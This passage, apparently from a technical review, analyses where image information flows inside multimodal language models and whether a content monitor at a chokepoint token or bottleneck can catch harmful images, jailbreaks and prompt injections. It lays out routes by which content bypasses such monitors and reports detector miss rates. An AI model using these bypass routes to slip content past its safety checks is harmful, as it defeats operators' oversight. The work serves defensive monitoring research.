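| Location | Shapes | 100.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location | Photographs | 55.7 | 22.7 | 89.9 | 95.8 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

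The route depends on the images as well as the task. For location, the model uses the direct pathway on simple shapes but the text-mediated one on photographs, perhaps because it first has to find the object among others. For relations, patching one layer at a time showed that the answer depends on the image tokens in early layers and on the question tokens from the middle layers onward, once the information has moved to them.

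Listing the possible answers in the prompt also makes the model rely more on the question tokens when it names objects. Rewording a question without changing the task or the form of the answer never changed the dominant pathway. A user can therefore move content between pathways with an ordinary change to the prompt, so a check on only one pathway would be incomplete.

This may partly explain the earlier LLaVA results. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used offered the model a choice of answers, such as "wood or metal". They saw a slight direct flow in only one type, which included questions about where an object was in the picture and didn't offer a choice of answers.

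Blocking the direct pathway does not hurt naming, although patching shows that the model uses this pathway for naming. Blocking the image-to-question links does more harm on the tasks where the model uses them. But accuracy on relations in photographs still falls only to about 50%, compared with 26.4% for a black image, so around 40% of the image's contribution reaches the answer by another route.

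Salazar and colleagues repeated the patching on Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found mostly the same dependence on task. LLaVA differed in using the text-mediated pathway for location even on shapes. Patching indicated that LLaVA used the direct pathway to name shapes, but blocking the image-to-question links reduced its accuracy on that task from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its score without an image. Either the direct pathway can't work alone in LLaVA, or the block disrupted the question tokens in some other way.

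Salazar and colleagues never blocked or patched the markers around the image or the special tokens of the chat format, so Qwen3-VL's end-of-image marker remained a possible path for image content throughout their experiments. They suggest that these tokens may explain why blocking the final token from attending to the question tokens had little effect, even on relations.

Kim and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B named the main object in a picture, hardly any image information went to the words of the question. It went to the label that opens the assistant's turn and to the colon after it, the final token. When the researchers let image content reach only these positions, and only through the most important attention heads, the model kept 97.7% of the answer's score. The label comes from the chat template and the user can't reword it, so it would be a more stable place for a probe than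 the question tokens. However, the experiment covered only object naming, and image information also reaches the colon directly, without passing through the label.

### Why knockouts and patching disagree

A simple model with invented numbers can reproduce the conflict. Suppose the direct pathway adds 4 points to the score of whichever animal it carries, the text-mediated pathway adds 2, and the model names the animal with the higher score. The photograph shows a cheetah:

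| Experiment | Cheetah | Bee-eater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 | 0 | Cheetah |
| Patch a bee-eater into the text-mediated pathway | 4 | 2 | Cheetah |
| Patch a bee-eater into the direct pathway | 2 | 4 | Bee-eater |
| Block the direct pathway | 2 | 0 | Cheetah |

Patching makes the two pathways compete, so it shows which one normally determines the answer. Blocking one pathway removes the competition, so even a weak signal in the other can determine the answer. Both experiments are correct because they measure different things.

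In the toy case, the second copy is there from the start, so blocking the direct pathway does not reroute anything. Salazar and colleagues' noise experiment suggests that the same is true of Qwen3-VL-4B, although they describe the model as rerouting through the question tokens when they block that pathway. The question-token vectors they patched in came from a normal run on the real image and already contained enough information for the right answer. An operator who used patching to find a model's normal route, and put a filter there, would leave the second copy in place.

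### Backup components

Text-only language models also have fallbacks, some of which do almost nothing until another part fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-known case in GPT-2 small. The model has to supply "Mary" at the end of a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. The model's output score for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

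Gong and colleagues proved that tests of one component at a time can miss such backups altogether. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed from the intact model. The difference appears only after the primary components are gone. They therefore score each candidate $u$ by how much its effect grows when they remove the primary set $S$:

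$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. The score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Erasing content at [EOI] is a form of knockout, so a filter that does this may activate any backup route that a knockout experiment can. Researchers could look for such a route in Emu3 by blocking [EOI], then also blocking groups of image tokens, and checking which groups matter more than they did when [EOI] was intact. Serra and colleagues tested these cuts separately. Emu3 kept half its captioning score without [EOI], but their results don't show which tokens supported the remaining performance.

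The routes that image information takes through a model may become harder to list as models grow. Kim and colleagues removed attention heads from ten multimodal models and found that stopping the flow of image information required removing many more heads than were needed to reproduce most of the model's performance. The gap widened with model size, which suggests that larger models have more redundant heads. Removing one head at a time was uninformative because, in 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

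Compensation also varies between tasks. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) blocked the image-to-question links in LLaVA-1.6-7B and estimated how much information about the answer remained in the last layer. The estimate rose by 8.6% for questions about relations, which they interpret as costly compensation, and fell by about 2% or less for questions that asked the model to choose an attribute or a category. These estimates can't be literal amounts of information, because in LLaVA-1.5-7B they come to 13.6 bits for a set of yes-or-no logical questions, whose answers carry at most one bit. But as a rough ranking of tasks, they agree with Salazar and colleagues, who also found that blocking these links affected relations most.

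### Traffic that never reaches the gate

When Chameleon or Emu3 generates an image from a text prompt, the new image positions attend directly to the text, so no part of the prompt passes through [EOI] before reaching the image.

The order of the prompt also matters. If the text comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to it, so a written instruction can change what they contain before [EOI] attends to them. Later text can attend to the same instruction directly, without going through [EOI].

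When a prompt contains two images, the tokens of the second can attend to those of the first. If each image has 1,024 tokens, this adds $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 \times 32$, or about 33.6 million, attention links. Content from the first image could reach the text through the second image's tokens, or through the second image's [EOI], where a probe trained on single images might not recognise it. Serra and colleagues used one image per prompt, so their results don't show whether this happens.

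Image content can also bypass the chokepoint through the model's own replies. Once the model has described a picture, its later words can attend to the description instead of the image. If an operator starts blanking [EOI] at the second question in a conversation, the model can still use its answer to the first.

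## Bottlenecks built in by design

Chameleon and Emu3 allow direct attention between image and text tokens, and training determines how much information passes through it. A designer can instead extend the attention mask, which already stops each token from attending to later ones, so that it also stops text tokens from attending to image tokens. All image information that reaches the text tokens must then pass through a token placed between the image and the text.

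### Closing the direct links

*VoCo-LLaMA* (Ye, Gan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design to save computation. It follows the LLaVA recipe, in which CLIP turns a 336 × 336 image into 576 tokens for a language model, and adds one trainable compression token between the image tokens and the user's text. Text tokens can attend to the compression token and earlier text, but not to the image tokens.

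Here is the mask for three image tokens, one compression token $c$ and two text tokens. Each row is a token that reads, each column is a token it might read, and 1 means that it can:

| | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $c$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | **0** | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
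| $t_2$ | **0** | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The six bold zeros are the only difference from an ordinary causal mask. Suppose only $v_1$ shows the animal. In the first layer, $v_2$, $v_3$ and $c$ can attend to $v_1$, but the text tokens can't. In the second layer, $t_1$ and $t_2$ can attend to $c$, which may now hold information about the animal. Longer routes, such as $v_1 \to v_3 \to c \to t_1 \to t_2$, also pass through $c$.

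To check that no route avoids $c$, delete its row and column:

$$A_{\text{without } c} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix splits into an image block and a text block with only zeros between them. Multiplying it by itself repeatedly gives the routes that span several layers, and each product has the same two blocks, so information can't get from the image to the text without passing through $c$, however many layers the network has. The feed-forward networks don't change this, because they process each position separately.

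The same argument holds for 576 image tokens and a reply of any length, since each new word gets the same kind of row as $t_2$. For the earlier prompt with 1,024 image tokens and 20 text tokens, this mask would remove all 655,360 direct links and keep the 640 links to the token in the middle.

Full mediation therefore holds exactly for every image and prompt, including images an attacker designs, because no choice of pixels can raise an attention weight that the mask sets to zero. Experiments on Chameleon could not establish this for untested images.

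The guarantee covers only the links the mask closes. A model that also edits pictures would need a second closed block between the old picture and the new one. If a prompt contains two pictures, the second compression token could still carry content from both.

### Training with the mask

An operator can't simply add the mask to a finished model. Ye and colleagues trained a comparison model with the extra token but left the direct links open, then tested it with the links closed. It scored 41.2 on VQAv2, compared with 77.7 with the links open. In Serra and colleagues' experiments, Pixtral and VILA-U scored about as low when their text couldn't read the image at all. Although the extra token was available throughout training, the comparison model had apparently stored very little image information in it.

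*Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that the block prevents. If the tokens that the model must predict can read the input directly, the model can copy information from there, and training does little to make it store that information in the bottleneck. The paper's search model uses the same block of zeros during training to prevent this.

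Closing the links from the first step can make training unstable, according to *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), a report on a robot model from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. In that model, 32 tokens form the only path from the cameras and the instruction to the robot's actions. Its developers phased the mask in, applying it at training step $t$ with probability

$$p_t = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{10{,}000}\right)$$

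At step 2,500, the links are closed in a quarter of cases. Because this training also gives the model practice at reading the image directly, the guarantee holds only while the software running the model applies the mask.

### What the bottleneck costs

Two later designs vary the idea. *Hybrid Token Compression for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presented HTC-VLM, which adds four tokens made from discrete codes to the usual 576 and passes all 580 through one compression token. The codes are meant to preserve the identity of objects, which the team thought a single continuous vector would blur. In *Fwd2Bot* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2025), the model summarises the image in up to 32 vectors and then answers from those alone.

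The scores below come from each design's own tables. The first column of numbers is the uncompressed model for both one-token designs, and Fwd2Bot has its own:

| Test | No compression | VoCo-LLaMA, 1 token | HTC-VLM, 1 token | No compression (Fwd2Bot) | Fwd2Bot, 32 tokens | Fwd2Bot, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 85.0 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
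| GQA (objects and relations) | 61.1 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 77.7 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 74.5 |
| MMBench (mixed skills) | 64.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| MME (perception, in points) | 1,487 | 1,323 | 1,265 | 1,511 | 1,472 | 1,403 |
| SEED-Bench (includes counting and position) | 57.9 | 53.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 66.5 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 67.7 |
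| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | – | – | – | 58.2 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

Both one-token papers report "retention", the share of the image's contribution that survives the bottleneck. They set zero at the score of the comparison model with the untrained bottleneck, so VoCo-LLaMA's retention on VQAv2 is (72.3 − 41.2) / (77.7 − 41.2), or 85%. Ye and colleagues report an average of 83.7% over seven tests for VoCo-LLaMA, and Zhang and colleagues report 87.2% for HTC-VLM.

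HTC-VLM's lead depends on ScienceQA, where its retention is 121% but the image adds only 5.8 points. On the other six tests, its average retention is 81.6%, below the 84.1% calculated from VoCo-LLaMA's original figures. HTC-VLM does beat the lower scores that Zhang and colleagues got when they reran VoCo-LLaMA. The discrete codes may help, but the evidence for them is weaker than the overall average suggests.

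Compression reduces accuracy least on questions about whether an object is present, and more on questions about fine detail. With four tokens, Fwd2Bot loses 1.6 points on POPE and 5.7 on TextVQA. HTC-VLM also gets worse at reading text. Even with 192 compression tokens, it scores 52.0 on questions about text in pictures, against 58.3 without compression, although its GQA score is no lower. VoCo-LLaMA loses some information about position. In a model trained to locate objects from a description, compressing to a single token lowered accuracy on one standard benchmark from 87.0% to 83.3%. Accuracy was 85.2% with eight tokens.

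These losses are modest, and an operator might accept them to keep content from bypassing the bottleneck. But because so little is lost, a narrow bottleneck doesn't remove much dangerous content by itself. Fwd2Bot can usually still read an instruction written into a picture, since four tokens preserve about 90% of the TextVQA score.

### Checking the summary between passes

In Fwd2Bot, the language model runs twice. The first pass receives the image tokens, a fixed prompt ("Summarize the image in a few words.") and a set of trainable summary tokens. The vectors that come out at the summary positions form the summary $S$. The second pass receives only $S$ and the user's question $q$:

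$$S = f_1(\text{image}), \qquad \text{answer} = f_2(S, q)$$

Both passes use the same underlying network, each with its own small set of adapter weights. During training, the error in the answer propagates back through $S$ to the first pass, so the model learns to write summaries that the second pass can use.

Bulat and colleagues designed the system to store $S$ in a database and answer questions later. Between the two passes, $S$ is therefore ordinary data outside the network. An operator could add a program $g$ that decides whether to release it:

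$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} f_2(S, q) & \text{if } g(S, q) = \text{allow} \\ \text{refusal} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Using two passes solves the timing problem of a probe inside a single pass, because the check runs before any information reaches a text position. The second pass can run in a separate process or on a separate machine that never receives the image, so its isolation doesn't depend on every layer applying a mask correctly.

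Unlike a check at [EOI], the program $g$ can also take the question into account, and it can run again for each question and return a different verdict. But the summary is written before anyone asks a question, so it has to include whatever may be needed to answer later ones.

VoCo-LLaMA allows a similar check. Its mask makes it possible to process the image first, save what the text will need from the compression token, and load that when the text arrives. What the program would have to inspect is much larger than the phrase "one token" suggests, because text tokens read the compression token in every layer. The saved data consists of a key and a value from each of 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each:

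$$32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes}$$

Ye and colleagues report that VoCo-LLaMA's single token takes up 0.525 MB, more than the 0.34 MB of the original picture at three bytes per pixel. The token is therefore a chokepoint but not, in theory, a capacity bottleneck, although the lower scores show that the trained model doesn't use all of that capacity. Fwd2Bot passes on only the vectors from the last layer, so its 32-token summary takes up 0.26 MB and its four-token summary 0.03 MB.

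With either design, the operator can be sure the check runs on everything that passes from the image to the text. This satisfies the requirement that a reference monitor is always invoked, at least for this flow. It does not guarantee that the program can identify what the summary contains.

### What the summary contains

The summary is a list of numbers that the model learns to produce for its own use. Training does not reward VoCo-LLaMA or HTC-VLM for making the summary understandable to people or other programs.

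Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to recover object and detail labels from HTC-VLM's compression token. The probes were right 27% of the time for objects and 31% for details, although the model answers most questions about pictures correctly. The probes had only 776 examples, which may explain part of the failure. They also used the token's vector from after the last layer. In the forward pass the paper describes, no text token attends to that vector, because each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's output. An inspector would need to look at the token's vectors in earlier layers.

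Training also determines what gets into the summary. Zhang and colleagues describe a competition for space between the identity of objects, $S$, and fine details, $D$. If the bottleneck $z$ can hold at most $C$ bits and the two kinds of information are independent, then

$$I(z; S) + I(z; D) \le C$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that $z$ contains about each. They conclude that details will crowd out objects, because a picture has far more detail in it. But this assumes that training rewards rebuilding the picture. HTC-VLM's training rewards the right answer to a question, so what the token keeps depends on which questions the training data asks. A designer can't write into the mask that faces must stay out or that weapons must be recorded clearly.

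Fwd2Bot shows that a designer can make the summary easier to read by changing the training. Bulat and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which moves the average of the summary vectors towards the model's representation of a matching caption. With a 16-token summary, the closest caption belonged to the right MS-COCO picture 70.2% of the time, up from 47.0% without this loss. Adding the loss left TextVQA accuracy at 54.2 and raised the MME score.

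An operator could compare such a summary with written descriptions of forbidden content. This would probably work best for the main subject of a picture, because the summary averages all the vectors and, as Bulat and colleagues note, short captions favour coarse details. A small sign in the background could appear in only one or two vectors and hardly affect the average.

Withholding only part of the summary would be risky because the tokens don't divide the content cleanly. Earlier tokens tend to hold the general content and later ones the finer details. Removing the first eight of 32 tokens lowered performance by about 10%, which Bulat and colleagues take as a sign that the tokens partly duplicate each other.

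### The missing safety tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of VoCo-LLaMA, HTC-VLM or Fwd2Bot as a safety measure. Their developers measured speed, storage and accuracy on ordinary pictures, but didn't put a content filter on the summary or try to get forbidden content past one.

Experiments on token pruning, which discards some image tokens and lets the text tokens attend to the rest, suggest that reducing the amount of visual information isn't enough to make a model safer. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL on three collections of harmful requests. Without compression, the model refused 20.4% of them on average. With four existing compression methods, the rate stayed between 19.8% and 22.7%. It rose to 33.7% only when the team removed the image tokens that received the least attention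 from the text, at layers chosen for their effect on safety. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that pruning made models more vulnerable to small changes in the image, especially when few tokens remained.

The closest tests of a two-pass design use a summary in plain words. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question about a picture and then judge whether its own answer was harmful. If so, the model wrote a description of the picture and answered again from the description alone. For pictures that combined a harmful scene with written keywords, the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 86.4%.

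Gou and colleagues also tried giving the model the image along with the description. On a set of harmful requests paired with innocent pictures, the share of harmless answers fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. This is the closest thing to a direct test of closing the bypass, and the result favours closing it. But their method uses the description step only when the model classifies its first answer as unsafe.

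Sending every picture through a description has had mixed results. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a text-only model answer from captions written by Qwen3.5-4B, before any safety training. Average scores were lower than when Qwen3.5-4B answered from the picture itself, falling from 56.4 to 46.6 on six visual tests and from 57.0 to 39.4 on five safety tests. With the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, the safety average rose from 38.3 to 42.8. Part of the difference may come from using another model to write the answers. The paper's recommended method trains the model to write a caption first but lets it keep reading the image, so the caption isn't a chokepoint.

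Captions can reduce safety when they omit the detail that makes a request dangerous. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested everyday requests in which only the picture shows the risk. Replacing the pictures with captions didn't help two of three models and improved the third by less than five points. For example, someone might photograph two cleaning products that are poisonous when mixed and ask how to mix them. If the caption omits the labels, a filter finds no forbidden content, but the model can't identify the danger either.

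## Recognising harmful content at a chokepoint

If a caption omits the labels on two cleaning products, the vector at [EOI] might still encode them, but a program would have to recognise the danger from the vector's 4,096 numbers. Premise 3 requires the program to do this with error rates the operator can accept.

### From a vector to a decision

A monitor at [EOI] would copy the token's vector $h$ at a chosen layer, compute a score with a probe, and act if the score reaches a threshold $\kappa$:

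$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{act if } s \ge \kappa$$

In Chameleon-7B, the patching results suggest probing around layer 12. To set the threshold $\kappa$, the operator runs the probe on harmless images that weren't used to train it. With 1,000 such images and a target of 5% false alarms, $\kappa$ is the score that 950 of them fall below.

When the probe detects harmful content, the software can log the detection and let the model reply, or it can refuse the request, or it can replace the state. The replacement could be a vector from a harmless picture, as in Serra and colleagues' animal swaps, or the original vector minus a component associated with harm. Refusing is more dependable because, after a replacement, text positions can still attend directly to the image tokens.

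Applying the same edit to a model's internal state for every image is usually a poor idea. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) compared fixed edits with edits whose strength depended on a predicted risk score. Strong fixed edits made attacks much less successful but badly damaged ordinary answers. The risk-based edits gave a better trade-off, so even a filter that edits states needs a good detector.

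### Present, used and readable

Harmful content is present at a token if the token's vector carries any information about it. The model uses that content if changing it would change the reply. A monitor can read it if a particular probe recovers it from new images with few enough errors.

One of these properties can hold without the others. LLaVA's [EOI] contains some information about the animal's class in the early layers, but replacing the token's vector doesn't change which animal the model names. Content can also be present in a form that a given probe can't detect. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token of three text models and examined the harmful prompts they missed. These prompts differed from harmless ones at that token, but 96–98% of the average difference, measured by squared length, lay in directions the probes didn't use.

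A model may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied jailbreaks, in which a model answers a harmful request that it should refuse. Linear probes on the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B almost perfectly separated harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers included a safety warning.

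*SafeDepth* (2026) found a similar gap by skipping single layers. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping one later layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer. In the examples it examined closely, a probe at layer 16 had already strongly identified the prompt as harmful. This gap is useful to an operator because a probe can flag a request that the model would go on to answer.

Serra and colleagues tested [EOI] for animal classes and caption content, but not for harm.

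### One verdict for every question

The causal mask keeps later text from affecting [EOI] in any layer, so when the image comes first, the token's vector can't depend on the question.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, confirmed that image tokens' vectors in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B don't depend on the prompt that follows the image. When they replaced the prompt with another of the same length, the vectors changed by exactly 0.0 in every layer.

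This lets the operator's software run the image and [EOI] through the whole network first, check the result, and process the question only if the image passes. But the check then has to give an image the same verdict whatever the question is.

Two users might submit the same ordinary photograph of a street with security cameras. One asks what time of day it is, and the other asks how to disable the cameras before a burglary. The [EOI] vector is identical in both cases, so no probe on it can tell the requests apart. A filter on the text could catch the second request, because the words alone reveal the intent.

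Sometimes the text alone doesn't reveal the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a procedure for generating questions that look innocent until the reader sees the picture. In one example, a photograph shows a person standing at the edge of a high rooftop and looking down, which makes the question about self-harm.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler case:

| | "Describe this dish" | "How do I serve this dish?" |
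|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled food | Harmless | Harmful |

A check on the image alone must treat both requests about spoiled food alike, so it either blocks a harmless description or allows the harmful request. We can put a ceiling on its performance with AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Even a perfect detector of spoiled food ranks the harmful case above only the two fresh-food cases and ties with the third:

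$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.83$$

The operator could combine a score for the image with one for the text. If spoiled food adds 1 and a request to serve it adds 1, the four cases score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 1.5 picks out the harmful one. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on 600 groups of four cases. They concatenated separately computed image and text vectors and trained one linear probe on the result. It ranked the harmful case first in 93.0% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2. A probe on the last prompt token, which can attend to both the image and the request, did so in 95.8% and 93.0%.

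The image vectors in that test came from the last prompt token with the request removed, so the result doesn't show that [EOI] would work as well. Adding scores also can't express every policy. Bleach and vinegar give off a poisonous gas when mixed, so "Can I add bleach to this?" is dangerous with a photograph of vinegar but not with one of bleach, and the reverse is true of "Can I add vinegar to this?" The first question requires the vinegar photograph to have the higher image score and the second requires the bleach photograph to, so no sum can satisfy both.

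### Putting the question first

If the text comes before the image, [EOI] can attend to the request. Zhang and colleagues also tested this order and found that changing the prompt altered values in the image tokens' vectors by up to 155.7. The street photograph could therefore produce a different [EOI] vector for the burglar.

A probe at [EOI] might not recognise the burglar's intent. Serra and colleagues' main experiments put the image first, so it is unclear how much of an earlier request Chameleon or Emu3 stores at [EOI]. A probe trained on image-first prompts might also fail when the request comes first, because the request changes the vector at [EOI] even when the picture is the same.

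An operator could make the software put every question before the image and train the probe on that order. In a conversation, though, follow-up questions come after the image, so the software would have to insert the image again after each one. Each insertion adds 1,024 tokens for an image of Chameleon's usual size.

### The closest test to a probe at [EOI]

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a safety probe at [EOI] itself. The closest work is a linear probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on the average of all the image tokens' vectors. Like [EOI], these tokens come before the question, so this probe can't take the question into account either.

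They tested it on VSCBench and MSSBench, two collections in which the danger depends on the situation. No image appeared in both the training and test sets, and they chose the threshold on separate data for a target of 5% false alarms. For comparison, they ran the model a second time with a safety policy in the prompt and trained a probe on the result:

| Model | Test | Image probe: caught | Image probe: false alarms | Second pass: caught | Second pass: false alarms |
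|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VSCBench | 41.3% | 3.0% | 52.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MSSBench | 29.9% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | VSCBench | 34.9% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | MSSBench | 40.3% | 6.7% | 26.0% | 3.3% |

The image probe misses more than half of the harmful cases in every row, but it is fast. On Qwen3-VL-8B it takes 0.234 milliseconds per request, compared with 95.8 for a separate second pass.

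Qwen3-VL-8B's recall on MSSBench rose from 29.9% to 88.0% when the training and test sets could share photographs. Anyone evaluating a probe at [EOI] would need to rule out this kind of memorisation. Probes also transferred badly from one collection to the other. Their AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, so changing the threshold couldn't fix the problem.

A probe at Chameleon's [EOI] might do better than one on averaged image tokens, because the class is much easier to find at [EOI] than at the image tokens in the model's later layers. Plainly violent pictures may also be easier to recognise than the situational risks in these tests.

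### Detectors at the last token

Most detectors that read hidden states in multimodal models avoid the ordering limit by using the last token of the prompt. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built one for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Their reference set contains about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. For a new input, the detector finds the $k$ most similar last-token vectors in each layer, counts how many belong to malicious inputs, $m_\ell$, and averages the fractions over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

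$$\bar p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{m_\ell}{k}$$

With $k = 5$ and three layers in which 3, 4 and 5 neighbours are malicious, the score is 0.8. Azov and colleagues chose the settings for each model to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data. On new images, the results were:

| Model | Visual jailbreaks missed | Visual injections missed | False alarms on harmless images |
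|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 100% | 59% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate for Phi was over a hundred times the validation limit. Another configuration, with only the threshold adjusted for Phi, produced no false alarms on the same images and still caught nearly all the attacks. Small configuration choices can therefore greatly affect performance, and an operator can't tell from validation data alone which configuration will do well on new traffic.

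Many of the visual attacks are pictures of written instructions, while the harmless images come from question-answering datasets. The detector may have learned to tell these kinds of picture apart as well as to recognise malice, which would make the test easier than real use.

Detection also depends on which token the detector reads. On Gemma, it missed all 140 injections that Azov and colleagues had taken from one source and rendered as pictures of text. A version that averaged the vectors at all positions caught 76% of them. In all three models, the range of layers selected as best began later for images than for text, and in Gemma it also ended later. *HiddenDetect* (2025) similarly found that adding an image delays the internal signals associated with refusal until later layers.

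Wei and colleagues built a filter that edits the last token's vector. For each request, they run the model with and without the image and take the difference, $\Delta h$. They also compute a direction $d$ of length 1 that points from the average of 50 refused requests to the average of 50 successful jailbreaks. If the difference points far enough along $d$, they subtract that component:

$$\hat h = h - (\Delta h \cdot d)\,d \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert} > 0.2$$

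Suppose adding an image shifts the vector by a length of 10, with a component of 3 along $d$. The ratio is 0.3, so the filter subtracts $3d$. If the component is only 1, the ratio is 0.1 and the filter does nothing. Wei and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to have ratios above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1.

When LLaVA-1.5-7B received harmful requests with related pictures that also contained harmful keywords, the filter reduced the share of successful attacks from 84.9% to 12.4%. Where the text was vague and the picture supplied the harmful meaning, which is the case where an image filter is most needed, the share fell only from 67.0% to 35.3%. The clearest evidence of the harm from false alarms comes from ordinary tests, where the filter had little effect. The score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and scores on ScienceQA and MME didn't change.

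The last token isn't a chokepoint in the sense of premise 1, since earlier positions don't attend to it and later words of the reply can attend to the image directly. These filters are meant to change how the model responds rather than block image content. *SafePTR* (2025) comes closer to blocking the content by removing, in two early layers, the image and text tokens whose vectors are furthest from those of a safety instruction. It removes a fixed number of tokens because no single threshold worked across inputs and models.

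### A token inserted for the check

A probe that reads only one position can miss evidence elsewhere in the prompt. Doda's probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64–87% of the same requests inside a jailbreak prompt. They also wrongly flagged 23–36% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the harmful request, the probe detected it at the request's own tokens but not at the end of the prompt.

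Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless look-alike. A model of how the vectors change along the prompt caught 97–98% of jailbreaks, with a false-alarm rate of 6–15%. This suggests that a small weapon in an image could be recognisable at the patches that show it but not at [EOI].

An operator can also insert a token where it is most useful. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took the label that normally opens the assistant's turn in text models, inserted it partway through a reply, and trained a linear probe on its vector. Across several model families, the probe classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly. Probes on the last word of the reply did substantially worse, even though that word can attend to almost the same text.

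They then forced models to begin their replies with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. With the probe in place, the models stopped close to 100% of the time. In tests of Gemma-2-9B on ordinary tasks, the probe caused almost no unnecessary refusals.

In a multimodal model, an inserted label could attend to the image, the question and the reply so far, which would remove the ordering limit. Kim and colleagues found that object information in LLaVA-1.5-7B already goes to this label, which is some reason to expect it to collect image content. But the text-model results don't show that the label would reveal harm from a picture. Content can also affect the reply without passing through an inserted token, so blanking the token would not work as a filter.

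### One harmful image in 10,000

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when harmful images are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million images:

$$\text{true alarms: } 100 \times 0.95 = 95$$

$$\text{false alarms: } 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999$$

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, fewer than one in a hundred. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 168 hours. Refusing every flagged image would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

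The measured detectors would do worse if their test results carried over to this traffic:

| Detector | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical probe | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 |
| Image probe on Qwen3-VL-8B (VSCBench) | 41.3% | 3.0% | 41 | 29,997 |
| Last-token detector on Phi-3.5-vision | 100% | 11% | 100 | 109,989 |

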